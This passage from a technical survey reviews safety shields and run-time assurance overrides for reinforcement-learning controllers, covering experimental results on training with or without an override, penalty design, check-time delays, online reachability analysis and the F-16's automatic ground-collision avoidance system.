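The crossroads and gravity rewards include no penalty for violations, which Brorholt and colleagues counted separately. These rewards are therefore unlikely to favor a shield. At the crossroads, the shielded controller would score higher if the penalty for each unsafe episode were more than 11.1 points. In the gravity task, the break-even penalty is 23.2 points.

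In most of the experiments where shields raised reward, a violation counted as a loss. In one Snake experiment, where losing a game carried a 100-point penalty, a controller trained without a shield won 870 of 1,000 games and averaged 78.1 points. When Könighofer and colleagues added a shield to the same controller, it won 913 games and averaged 96.0 points. The shield raised performance because a collision loses the game, so avoiding collisions also served the controller's objective.

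Pranger and Könighofer found the same pattern in MiniGridSafe, their set of small grid worlds for testing shields. In one world, the controller earned a point for reaching a goal and lost one for slipping into lava. With shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, it earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In another world, a strict shield was computed as if a patrolling opponent always made the worst move for the controller. The shielded controller quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture. The software builds a model of each world automatically, but it stores every state individually, so it works only for small problems.

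A shield can also lower reward when violations are penalized. In another Snake experiment, the snake earned slightly less during training with a 1% shield threshold than with a 50% threshold, because the stricter shield kept it away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision. The opponent then had time to finish its own apples first.

Errors in the model can reduce both reward and safety. Waga and colleagues' method starts with no model and infers one from the controller's experience, treating situations as equivalent if they have led to similar results. After training, controllers trained with the shield earned more reward than unshielded ones on five of seven tasks. On a car-racing task, average reward rose from 376 to 622, and episodes in which the car spun out of control during training fell by about 77%. But in a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, reward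 fell from 0.37 to 0.07, and the share of safe test episodes fell from 80% to 73%. The researchers think the shield wrongly classed some useful moves as dangerous, which kept the controller from exploring them.

### When the machine cannot observe its state

A shield normally has to identify the machine's current state to look up the permitted actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes shields for simulated robots with noisy sensors or a limited view. A program tracks every state the robot could be in, given its past actions and observations. The shield allows an action only if the robot could still be certain of avoiding danger and eventually reaching its goal, whichever of those states it is in. The program requires a list of the possible transitions but not their probabilities. It also requires a complete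 list of possible states, which is harder to obtain outside physical control.

Calculating the shields took from 2 seconds for a task with 37 states to 167 seconds for one with 5,976. The benefit varied widely. In a maze of traps, a robot moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, but with the shield it reached the exit after about 47. In a task where the robot had to evade a faster one, the shield barely improved a trained controller. The shield seldom restricted the robot's choices, and the actions it blocked rarely led to a collision.

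In a third task, a rover had to cross a grid without running out of energy, and the shield made it turn back to recharge whenever it risked being stranded. When episodes were very short, an unshielded rover often reached its goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while the shielded rover ran out of time. This disadvantage disappeared in longer episodes, because the shielded rover had time to recharge and try again.

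Carr and colleagues also tested whether a controller trained with a shield could later work without it. They trained controllers for 5,000 episodes on each of six tasks, and in two of the four settings they began removing the shield after 1,000 episodes. The table gives the average number of episodes with a violation.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
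| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

The researchers phased out the shield by gradually lowering the probability of applying it from one to zero. This let the controller occasionally take an unsafe action and learn from the penalty. The shield was still acting for part of training, so the 5 violations afterwards are better evidence of what the controller had learned than the 27 during training. Only the permanent shield prevented every violation.

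The Snake controllers had no such transition. One trained with a shield throughout won 906 of 1,000 games with the shield on but only 698 without it, fewer than the 870 won by the controller that never had a shield. Könighofer and colleagues also tried penalizing the controller during training for every action the shield blocked, but this raised the number of wins without the shield only to 776. They suggest that the penalties were hard to learn from because they applied to moves that might cause a collision several steps later, rather than to the collision itself.

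## Training with the override on or adding it afterwards

The Snake controllers in the previous section lost more games when the researchers removed a shield that had been on throughout training. If engineers instead train a controller without the override and add it only for deployment, the controller will face interventions it has never experienced.

The earlier estimate of what a robot loses when a shield blocks its short path holds only if the robot then takes the long one. A controller trained without the shield may have learned only to drive to the short path. When the shield stops it at the entrance, it keeps proposing the same move until time runs out, and the robot earns nothing. A controller trained with the shield would have found the short path closed from the start and could have learned to use the long one.

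Training under the override has a different drawback, because the learner may receive no penalty for unsafe proposals. Suppose a car's learned controller proposes to accelerate towards a wall and the fallback brakes instead. The car stops safely, so training does not correct the controller. It can keep making the same proposal while the override is there to reject it, and may crash if the override is removed.

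### Which action the learner records

During training, the program stores each step as a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Krasowski and colleagues describe four ways to store a step in which the override changed the action:

- Store the proposed action with the reward that the executed action earned.
- Store the proposed action, but subtract a penalty from the reward.
- Store the executed action with the reward it earned.
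- Store both actions, with a penalty on the proposed one.

In the car example, storing only the proposed action credits acceleration with a safe stop that braking produced. Storing only the executed action correctly links braking to the stop, but leaves no record that accelerating was a mistake. A penalty adds that information, as does Phan and colleagues' retraining method, described earlier, which simulates what the rejected action would have done.

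The best option also depends on the learning algorithm. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is on-policy, which means it assumes that the current version of the controller chose the actions it learns from. Storing the override's actions violates that assumption. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy, so it can also learn from other actions, including the override's.

### A comparison of 880 controllers

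In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 controllers to separate the effects of these choices. One task was to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright. The other two were spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The override enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached.

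The researchers trained ten controllers, each from a different random seed, for every combination of task, algorithm (PPO or SAC), override and training method. They tested each controller 100 times with the override and 100 times without it.

On the pendulum, every method worked except PPO with the executed action stored. Those PPO controllers needed the override in 28 of 200 steps, and without it the average run lasted 65 steps before the pendulum broke the limit. SAC controllers that stored the executed action kept the pendulum up in every run, with or without the override.

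SAC rarely docked the spacecraft with any training method, so the docking results below are all for PPO. The first table covers the two-dimensional task with a switching override that predicts the fallback's path.

| Training method | Docked, override on | Docked, override off | Steps with an intervention, override on | Steps in violation, override off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 190.7 | 143.9 |
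| No override, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Override, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 137.1 | 147.8 |
| Override, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 108.1 | 147.6 |
| Override, executed action stored | 2% | 0% | 456.0 | 90.1 |

Hamilton and colleagues treat a large drop in performance without the override as a sign of reliance, but much of the drop seems to come from controllers that never learned the speed limits. Removing the override lowered the success rate by 58 percentage points for controllers trained with it and without a penalty. It also lowered the rate by 47 points for controllers trained with neither, which could not have learned to rely on it. The override compensates for a controller's failure to learn the limits, whether or not it was present in training.

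The success rate also understates how much a controller relies on the override, because a spacecraft can break the speed limit on the way and still dock. Controllers trained without a penalty, using a switching override based on a formula for the recoverable set, docked in 85% of runs with the override on and 83% with it off. With it off, however, they broke the limits at about 155 of 230 steps.

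### What late addition cost in docking

The next table compares two training methods across the same four types of override that Dunlap and colleagues tested on docking. One method trains the controller without an override and penalizes violations, and the other trains it with the override on and penalizes interventions. The figures are the percentages of runs in which the spacecraft docked.

| Task and override | Trained without override: tested without | Trained without override: override added | Trained under override: tested with | Trained under override: override removed |
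|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, switching, formula | 68.3 | 67.2 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| 2D, switching, predicted path | 92.7 | 91.0 | 73.1 | 46.0 |
| 2D, correcting, formula | 69.2 | 68.3 | 93.3 | 79.7 |
| 2D, correcting, predicted path | 75.5 | 78.1 | 94.8 | 76.9 |
| 3D, switching, formula | 88.7 | 89.9 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| 3D, switching, predicted path | 78.8 | 80.5 | 89.0 | 91.9 |
| 3D, correcting, formula | 88.9 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
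| 3D, correcting, predicted path | 79.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

Adding the override after training changed the success rate by less than three points in seven of the eight rows, even where it intervened often. In the two-dimensional task, the formula-based filter changed the command at 135 of 794 steps (17%), but success fell by only 0.9 points and the average run became 3% longer. The controllers had already learned to respect the speed limits, so the filter's corrections did little to disrupt them.

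Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training without an override and penalizing violations works best, and that penalized training with the override on is second best. They based this ranking on tests with the override off. For an engineer who intends to keep the override on, the relevant comparison is between the two middle columns. Excluding the last row, success with the override on averaged 89% for controllers trained with it and 80% for controllers that had it added after training.

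That nine-point advantage may be partly chance. According to the paper's description of the method, the four two-dimensional groups in the first column all trained the same way, without the override, yet their success rates ranged from 68.3% to 92.7%. The group with 92.7% is in the row for switching with a predicted path in two dimensions, the only row in which adding the override after training did better.

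### A filter that overruled every command

In the last row, adding the filter after training cut the success rate from 79.6% to 3.4%, and the filter changed the command at every step of an average run of 724 steps. Controllers trained under the same filter docked in only 2.9% of runs, so lack of experience with it cannot be the main explanation for the low success rate.

Three groups of controllers trained with the filter on, each with a different way of recording interventions. When the researchers tested them with the filter still on, all three had identical average success, run length and reward, to four decimal places. But the average size of the filter's corrections differed by a factor of seven, so the controllers were evidently proposing different commands and the filter was turning them into the same flights.

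The learned controller had no apparent influence on the spacecraft, so no training method could have helped. The filter may have been faulty or extremely conservative. The task was not the obstacle, since the formula-based filter intervened at only 62 of 719 steps in three-dimensional docking and reduced success by just over one point. If an override acts at every step, engineers should check it before retraining the controller.

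### A late shield on a car's cruise control

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared shields applied during and after training on five simulated tasks, including a voltage converter and an oil pump. Controllers trained with the shield generally performed better than those shielded only after training. Unshielded controllers with a low penalty for safety violations performed best, but they were unsafe.

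The paper gives the most detail on cruise control, where a car must follow another as closely as possible without crashing. When the shield rejects an action, several safe ones may remain, so the researchers also tried different ways of choosing among them. Lower costs are better.

| Controller and choice of replacement action | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Shield added later, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
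| Shield added later, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Shield added later, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Shield added later, controller's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Trained under the shield | 6,912 | – |

Training under the shield reduced the cost by 39% compared with adding the shield after training and replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones. The best choice of replacement action closed only 14% of that gap. Most of the loss must therefore have come from what the controller did between interventions, which a better replacement action cannot fix. The late-added shield with the lowest cost also intervened most often, so reducing interventions would have been the wrong goal here.

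The results probably differ from those for docking because the docking controllers had learned more about safety beforehand. Penalties during training had taught them to obey the speed limits almost perfectly. The cruise controllers in this table were trained with a penalty of only 10 for a safety violation, in a task whose total cost ran into the thousands, so their training did little to discourage the situations in which the shield would later intervene.

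### Replacing, correcting and blocking during training

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three forms of override during training on a pendulum and a simulated drone that had to hover. They used five learning algorithms, including PPO and SAC, with ten random seeds for each setup. Every protected controller stayed safe throughout, while the unprotected ones kept breaking the safety limits even after their performance levelled off.

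On the drone, replacing unsafe actions gave the highest average reward and needed fewer interventions than correcting them. The replacement was a safe action chosen at random, not a fallback controller's command. Random replacement makes the learner try a wider range of safe actions than correction does. The paper reports that a fixed fallback action combined with a penalty was also among the best methods.

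The result for blocking is harder to generalize. To block continuous actions, the researchers rescaled all the controller's commands to fit inside a box of safe commands, which had to have the same centre as the full range. This can exclude many safe commands, especially when they lie mostly to one side. Blocking might do better with a less restrictive design or with a small set of discrete actions.

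Penalizing interventions gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate for both replacement and correction. Controllers trained with this penalty received more reward than the average unprotected controller. Storing the executed action improved performance with correction but reduced it with replacement.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain why correcting actions makes learning difficult. Suppose a filter limits acceleration to 2 m/s². Proposals of 3 and 8 m/s² both become 2 and earn the same reward, so the learner cannot tell that 3 was closer to the limit. They call this action aliasing. A penalty of 0.1 for each m/s² of correction would distinguish the proposals by reducing their rewards by 0.1 and 0.6.

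A fixed penalty would be the same for both proposals. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties proportional to the correction often led to better controllers than fixed penalties or no penalty. They also cite a 2025 study by Bejarano and colleagues that confirmed this on real drones.

They also compare two ways of including a filter in training. The program can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the learner discovers its effects by trial and error, or build it into the controller as a final layer and calculate how each correction affects learning. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable performance is the same for both. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the controller, but with suitable penalties that design performed as well as or better than treating the filter as part of the environment. The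 study covers only correction, so it does not test whether replacement is still the best of the three forms.

### How large the penalty should be

A penalty has to be large enough to change the controller's behaviour but not so large that the controller stops attempting the task. Suppose a robot earns 10 on a fast route with four interventions, 9 on a careful route with one, and nothing if it stands still. With a penalty of p per intervention, the fast route scores 10 − 4p and the careful route scores 9 − p. The fast route is best if p is below 1/3, the careful route if p is between 1/3 and 9, and standing still if p is above 9.

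The range is narrower if interventions are hard to avoid. If people moving around the site cause three interventions even on the careful route, p has to be between 1 and 3.

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, encountered both problems in a simulated task where a robot had to reach the right button while avoiding moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention did not change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the controller learned to avoid the shield above all else, and its task performance dropped sharply.

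They developed two alternatives that need no such tuning. Their robot carries out each action over several short time steps, and the shield makes an emergency stop if it cannot verify the next step, so an action can begin safely and end in an abrupt stop. Both alternatives check the entire action and a stop after it before the robot starts moving. If the check fails, proactive replacement tries random actions until one passes. Proactive projection instead looks for a nearby target, usually the farthest point the robot can reach along its intended path without a conflict. The shield remains active in case neither method finds a suitable action.

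In a simulation of a robot arm working near a person, the ordinary shielded controller triggered an emergency stop in 2.5% of steps. Replacement and projection both reduced this to about 0.25%, replacement with no loss of performance and projection with a slight loss. In the button task and three other navigation tests, projection again cut emergency stops substantially and slightly reduced reward. Replacement helped less in these tests because the random search often failed to find a safe action.

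These figures count only emergency stops. Changing an action in advance is also an intervention, so the total number of changed actions may not have fallen by a factor of ten. The benefit comes from replacing an abrupt stop, and the recovery time after it, with a small early change.

Thumm and colleagues also tried a training method that sets a limit on the number of interventions and automatically adjusts the penalty to meet it. In the navigation tests, its controllers earned less reward than those with proactive projection. On the robot arm, it never produced a controller that both performed well and avoided interventions, even after extensive tuning.

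### Learning to work without the override

Some overrides are practical only during training, for example because they need too much computing power for the finished machine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method for training a controller under an override and then removing the override. The override compares the estimated risk of an accident if the machine takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback with the risk if it follows the fallback immediately. It intervenes if the first risk exceeds the second by more than a threshold η. The training program treats each intervention as the end of the run and gives a reward of −1.

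The paper proves two limits on how the finished controller performs without the override:

performance loss ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε

accident risk ≤ R + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

The performance loss is relative to any other controller engineers choose for comparison, such as the best safe one. P is the probability that this comparison controller would trigger the override. R is the override's estimate of the fallback's risk from the start of a run, and σ allows for the override underestimating risks. The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later steps, and ε is how far the trained controller falls short of the best possible result in the penalized training problem.

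Suppose γ is 0.99 and each step earns between 0 and 1, so the highest possible total is 100. If the best safe controller would have a 5% probability of triggering the override, the performance loss is at most 10 plus ε. Training with the override on may not recover this loss, because the learner never explores past the point where the override intervenes.

The safety limit is much harder to make useful. Training that comes within 1% of the highest possible total would usually count as excellent, but ε would then be 1, which puts the limit on accident risk above 100% and so guarantees nothing. To add no more than one percentage point of risk, ε would have to be 0.01, or one ten-thousandth of the highest total. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 would relax this requirement by replacing ε with ε/100 in the safety formula, and in this example the limit on performance loss would still be 10 plus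 ε.

The proofs assume that an accident ends the run with no further reward. R is small only if the fallback is safe from the usual starting states, but the proofs don't require the fallback to be safe everywhere. In every state, the learner must also have at least one action that doesn't trigger the override.

That last condition mattered in an experiment with a simulated running robot that had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. One override used a simple rule based on the predicted height after the next action. It prevented every violation during training, but the controllers were consistently unsafe after Wagener and colleagues removed it. They think the rule probably blocked every available action in some states. A controller could then collect rewards on the way to such a state and incur the penalty at the end. Controllers trained with overrides that planned several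 steps ahead also stayed safe without them.

### When training under the override lowers its cost

Training with the override on helps mainly when the controller would otherwise learn behaviour that the override blocks. The cruise controllers apparently learned such behaviour when trained without the shield, and training them under it cut the cost by 39%. The docking controllers had already learned the limits from penalties, so adding the override afterwards usually lowered their success rate by less than three points, which left little to gain from training with it on.

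Engineers can check which case they face by running a finished controller with and without the override and comparing performance. In simulation, they can do this even if the controller is unsafe on its own. Counting interventions is a poor substitute, since one docking filter changed 17% of commands with almost no effect on success. If performance drops sharply, further training under the override is worth trying, as long as the override permits another good way to do the task. Such training would not have helped with the docking filter that overruled every command.

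The controller also needs a signal that its proposal was wrong. Penalties improved both replacement and correction in Krasowski and colleagues' tests. In most of the docking tests, they reduced reliance on the override but did not eliminate it. In two-dimensional docking with a predicted path, success still fell from 73% to 46% when the switching override was off. A controller trained with an override should therefore keep using it unless separate tests show that the controller is safe alone.

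Almost all of this evidence comes from small simulated tasks in which training from scratch takes little compute. For a large controller that already works, it may be more practical to continue training under the override, as Phan and colleagues did with their rover. Hamilton and colleagues suggest, as future work, comparing that approach with training under the override from the start.

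## Computing time and delay

Training can make interventions rarer, but the override still has to check every action. The machine keeps moving during the check, so a slow override has to act earlier, or the machine has to travel more slowly. Four quantities are easy to confuse here:

- *Average check time* is the mean time for one decision, and it shows how much processor time the override uses.
- *Worst-case check time* is the longest that any decision can take.
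- *Delay before the fallback acts* runs from the moment a danger arises until the machine responds. It includes the age of the sensor data, the wait for the next check, the check itself and the response of the brakes or motors.
- *Offline preparation* is the computing and human work that engineers finish before the machine starts.

### From delay to lost speed

A vehicle that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres, to stop. Every 100 milliseconds of delay adds 2 metres. Suppose the sensor data are 50 milliseconds old, the next check is up to 100 milliseconds away, the check takes 20 milliseconds, and the brakes take 200 milliseconds to respond. The worst-case delay is 370 milliseconds, so the override has to start braking at least 47.4 metres from an obstacle. Halving the check time would reduce that distance by only 20 centimetres.

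If the vehicle's sensors reach only 40 metres, the override cannot act earlier, so the vehicle has to drive slower. With a delay of T seconds, its highest safe speed v, in metres per second, satisfies v²/10 + T·v = 40. That speed is 19.5 m/s for a delay of 100 milliseconds, 18.2 m/s for 370 milliseconds and 15.6 m/s for one second. The lower limit applies all the time, even if the override never intervenes, so the intervention rate does not measure the lost speed.

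Because of delay, a filter's command may also be safe for the state in which the calculation began but unsafe by the time the machine carries it out. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi et al., 2026) therefore tightens the barrier condition. If the machine applies each new command T seconds after the calculation starts, the condition needs a margin of slightly more than (a + b)·T, where a is an upper bound on how fast the old command can become unsafe while it remains in force, and b is the corresponding bound for the new command. The margin grows in proportion to the delay, and beyond a certain delay some states have no command that satisfies the tighter condition.

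### Why the worst case governs the guarantee

In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) timed filters for a spacecraft inspection task that they estimate needs at most ten decisions a second. On a radiation-tolerant processor, a filter that used a formula for the recoverable set took about 0.12 milliseconds on average and at most 0.42 milliseconds. A filter that predicted a backup trajectory took at most 9.2 milliseconds.

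Another version tested the state at the end of a time step, which often makes the optimization nonlinear and much harder to solve. In one configuration, the middle half of its computation times averaged 8.8 milliseconds, but the mean of all the times was 317 milliseconds. The slowest calculation ran until the researchers' 60-second cut-off, and a spacecraft waiting for it would have missed 600 decisions.

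The filter's longest times also depended on the learned controller's proposals. With a neural network that received the full set of sensor inputs, the filter never took more than 62 milliseconds. With a network that received only position and velocity, its longest time ranged from 1.3 to 60 seconds, depending on the configuration. Dunlap and colleagues explain that safe proposals make the problem easier to solve. An override like this is a poor safeguard because it is likely to be slowest when the learned controller behaves badly.

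The paper concludes that every version of the filter except the nonlinear one can keep up with ten decisions a second, or one every 100 milliseconds. In tests on commercial boards, however, one run of the formula-based filter took 148 milliseconds and one run of the trajectory-predicting filter took 543 milliseconds. Both runs occurred in tests that included states that may have been outside the recoverable set.

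The longest time measured in a test may not be the worst case. If 10,000 independent checks all finish on time, the true rate of late checks could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, with 95% confidence. At ten checks a second, that would be about 11 late checks an hour. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) warns that rarely used branches of a program can hide delays, so engineers have to prove the time limit by analysing the program. Autenrieb and colleagues designed their filter algorithms to finish within a fixed number of operations, but they note that this alone does not establish a time limit on real hardware.

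The consequences of a delay depend on which calculation is late. In *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), a simulated robot had 5 milliseconds to calculate the commands that would bring it to a safe configuration. The calculation took 1.71 milliseconds on average and met the deadline in all but one of 423 samples (99.76%). One late result might not matter in routine control, but this calculation is for emergencies. The fallback can also start too late, as in the SOTER drone's 34 crashes.

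### Reachability analysis while the machine runs

Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state the machine could reach within a given time. Engineers traditionally did this offline because it was slow, but offline methods have limits too. In a 2014 talk, *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues considered simulating a machine from every point on a grid. With 11 state variables and 100 values for each, the grid has 10²² points. At one microsecond per simulation, simulating them all would take 317 million years.

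Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, moved part of the calculation to the running machine. Their method works as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains every state the machine could be in now.
2. Calculate how fast each side of the box could move outwards, and move the box forward by a short time step.
3. Check whether the box touches the unsafe region, and repeat until the end of the prediction horizon.
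4. If there is time left, halve the time step and start again to get a more precise result.
5. When time runs out, use the last complete result.

A simplified example shows why the program can stop after any complete pass. A car travelling at 10 m/s accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second, so it covers 11 metres. If the program uses a single one-second step and assumes the car moves at the step's highest speed throughout, it predicts 12 metres. Two half-second steps give 11.5 metres, and four quarter-second steps give 11.25. If an obstacle is 11.4 metres away, the first two passes report a possible collision and the third rules it out. Every pass overestimates the distance, so stopping early can cause a false alarm but cannot miss a collision, provided the model is right.

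Bak and colleagues combined this online calculation with a region in which they had proved offline that the fallback was safe. The learned controller could take the machine outside the region as long as the online calculation showed that the fallback could bring it back without breaking a limit. For an inverted pendulum, the usable region was 227% larger than with the offline method, and simulations suggested that the largest possible gain was 247%. The journal version of *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016) reports the first such calculation in real time on embedded processors, including small microcontrollers.

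Musau, Hamilton and colleagues later tested the approach on a one-tenth-scale racing car in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*. The car carried a Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots. They tested four learned controllers, including a camera-based neural network with 1.6 million parameters. The car made a decision every 50 milliseconds, and the program had 25 of those milliseconds to predict the car's motion over the next second. If the predicted motion reached a wall, the fallback took over.

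The checks took 9 to 11 milliseconds on average, and at most 0.07% of them exceeded the 25-millisecond budget. In the slowest setup, the longest check in each run averaged 31.6 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 17.8, so a check may have taken longer than the whole control period. If the car had switched to the fallback for the minimum of 1.25 seconds after every late check, then at the 0.07% rate the fallback would have replaced the learned controller for about a minute per hour.

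False alarms reduced performance far more. The car never crashed in 80 physical runs, but with the 25-millisecond budget the learned controllers were in command only 10% to 26% of the time. Most of the track was less than a metre wide, and the program's predictions kept the steering fixed for the whole second, so the predicted path often ran into a wall. More computing time cannot correct that assumption, and raising the budget from 10 to 25 milliseconds increased the controllers' average share of time in command only from 15.5% to 17.7%.

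In simulation, 93 of 1,440 runs ended in a collision. The program checked whether the car could hit something within a second, but not whether the fallback could still prevent a collision, and nobody had verified the fallback. Extending the check beyond one second removed the collisions in later tests.

These programs use whatever time they have, but that alone does not give a proven limit on their running time. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, showed that a single setting can fix both the precision and the maximum number of calculation steps, so a program can choose the precision that fits the time left before its deadline. The lowest worst-case limit they found on an Infineon microprocessor was 32.861 milliseconds, in which a vehicle at 20 m/s travels about 66 centimetres.

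### Proofs that leave room for new information

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, do the proof offline but leave some quantities for the system to estimate at runtime. In one example, a train must stop before a given point on a track whose slope is unknown. Engineers prove that the braking rule is safe for any correct upper limit on the slope's effect. As the train moves, an inference module uses noisy measurements to lower that limit, and the shield applies the rule with the new value.

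The train travels at 30 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², but the slope may cancel up to 3 m/s² of that. Without measurements of the slope, the shield has to allow for braking at only 1 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 450 metres. If measurements show that the slope cancels at most 1 m/s² along the way, the train can brake at 3 m/s² or more and needs at most 150 metres to stop.

With the adaptive shield, the controller earned an average reward of 7.0 on this task, compared with 5.5 with a fixed shield, which ignored the measurements. An unshielded controller earned 8.3 but crashed about 111 times during training. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the controller scored 6.6 with the adaptive shield, 6.7 with no shield and 4.5 with the fixed shield. Neither shield allowed a crash in the main tests. The guarantee is statistical, because a misleading run of measurements could produce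 a wrong limit. For the train, the researchers capped that risk at 0.1% over all of training.

Shielding took between 2.5% and 14.3% of training time, or 0.38 to 2.44 milliseconds per step. The inference module accounted for 77% to 98% of the shielding time, and its running time depended on how many measurements it combined. Checking the proposed action takes little time because it only requires evaluating a short formula. The program was written in unoptimized Python and ran on a large computer, so a faster version is probably possible. These figures do not show whether the shield would meet a deadline on a train's own processor, because they are averages and the percentages depend on how long the rest of training takes.

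The offline work consisted of 32 proofs across all the tasks. Software completed 27 of them with little or no human help, and an experienced user could finish each of the other five in under an hour.

### Making fewer checks

Checking less often also saves computing time. *Case Study* (2024), which tested reachability analysis on a small wheeled robot with a neural controller, suggests running the check only when necessary. Similarly, Ogri and colleagues' filter starts a new calculation only when the safety margin is running low or the current command has drifted too far from the desired one. In a simulated spacecraft approach, it solved 142 optimization problems, compared with 2,401 for a filter that ran at fixed intervals.

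The interval between commands has to adapt to the situation. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained controllers to choose both a command and how long to hold it. An override substitutes the fallback's command and the shortest permitted interval if it predicts that the result would be unsafe. On a simulated pendulum, the average interval was 0.397 seconds, about eight times the shortest. A conventional controller with a fixed interval of that length lost control of the pendulum. The learned controller kept it upright, but its overall angle error was more than 20 times that of the conventional controller at the shortest interval.

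### Check times compared

The next table compares check times with the time available for each decision. The processors range from microcontrollers to large computers, so the table does not rank the methods by speed. A dash means that only an average or a single measurement is available.

| Method | Typical time (ms) | Longest time (ms) | Time available (ms) | Offline preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
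| Lookup in a certified region (Jäger and colleagues) | 0.028 | 4.13 | 50 | About 100 minutes per fallback configuration |
| Filter with a formula (Dunlap and colleagues) | 0.12 | 0.42 | 100 | Formula for the recoverable set |
| Filter with a predicted trajectory (Dunlap and colleagues) | 0.5–5.6 | 9.2 | 100 | Fallback and model |
| Nonlinear filter (Dunlap and colleagues) | 4–15 | 60,000 (cut-off) | 100 | Formula for the recoverable set |
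| Reachability on a racing car (Musau and colleagues) | 9–11 | 31.6 | 50 | Model of the car and map of the track |
| Adaptive shield on a train (Feng and colleagues) | 0.38–2.44 | – | 1,000 | Proofs with open quantities |
| Online shield for Snake, 20 steps (Könighofer and colleagues) | Under 1,000 | About 3,000 | Until the next crossing | Model of the possible moves |

Offline work usually makes the online check faster. *CyFence* (2025) gives an example from an anti-lock braking system with a 5-millisecond control cycle. On a microcontroller, the safety check added 0.502 milliseconds to each cycle when it calculated a mathematical function and 0.027 milliseconds when it looked up its values in a table.

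But engineers who calculate a region in advance have to allow for every condition the machine might meet, which makes the override more conservative. Online reachability can use the machine's current state and surroundings, but it takes longer, as it did for Miller and colleagues' aircraft formation. It is also still conservative if its assumptions are crude, like the fixed steering assumed for the racing car. The adaptive shield avoids part of this trade-off by estimating only a few quantities online, but it needs a model that an expert has to write and prove safe.

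In most of these systems, the check causes little of the delay. The delivery robot needed its long prediction horizon mainly to cover errors in its model, so a more accurate model would probably recover more performance than a faster processor would.

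## Overrides in service on aircraft, spacecraft and driverless cars

Most of the overrides described so far ran in simulation or on small robots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service on the F-16 fighter since 2014, so it has a longer operational record. It takes control from a human pilot rather than a learned controller, but it shows what an override has to achieve before pilots will leave it switched on.

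In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### How the F-16 system decides

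The system is a switching override with one fallback manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5 g. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes how it decides when to act:

1. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. The path includes a short delay, the roll, the pull-up and a climb, and depends on the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust.
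2. It scans a stored terrain map around that path, divides the terrain into distance bands and keeps the highest point in each.
3. It compares the predicted path with this profile. While the path stays clear, the pilot keeps control.
4. At the last moment when the recovery would still work, the autopilot takes over. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

This tests recoverability, like the stored plan in the Black-Box Simplex method. Keeping only the highest point in each band makes the comparison simpler but somewhat more conservative, because a peak at the edge of the scanned area counts as if it lay straight ahead.

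The height at which the system must act varies widely. If an aircraft dives at an angle θ with its wings level and pulls out at constant speed v and n times the force of gravity, it loses a height of

h = (v²/g)·ln((n − cos θ)/(n − 1))

An aircraft pulling out of a dive at 400 knots (675 feet per second) and 5 g loses about 1,000 feet if the dive is 45 degrees and 54 feet if it is 10 degrees. A fixed trigger height that protected an aircraft in the steeper dive would constantly interrupt one in the shallower dive. The designers therefore measure the margin as the number of seconds the system could still wait before the recovery would only just clear the ground.

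### Why nuisance ranked above collisions

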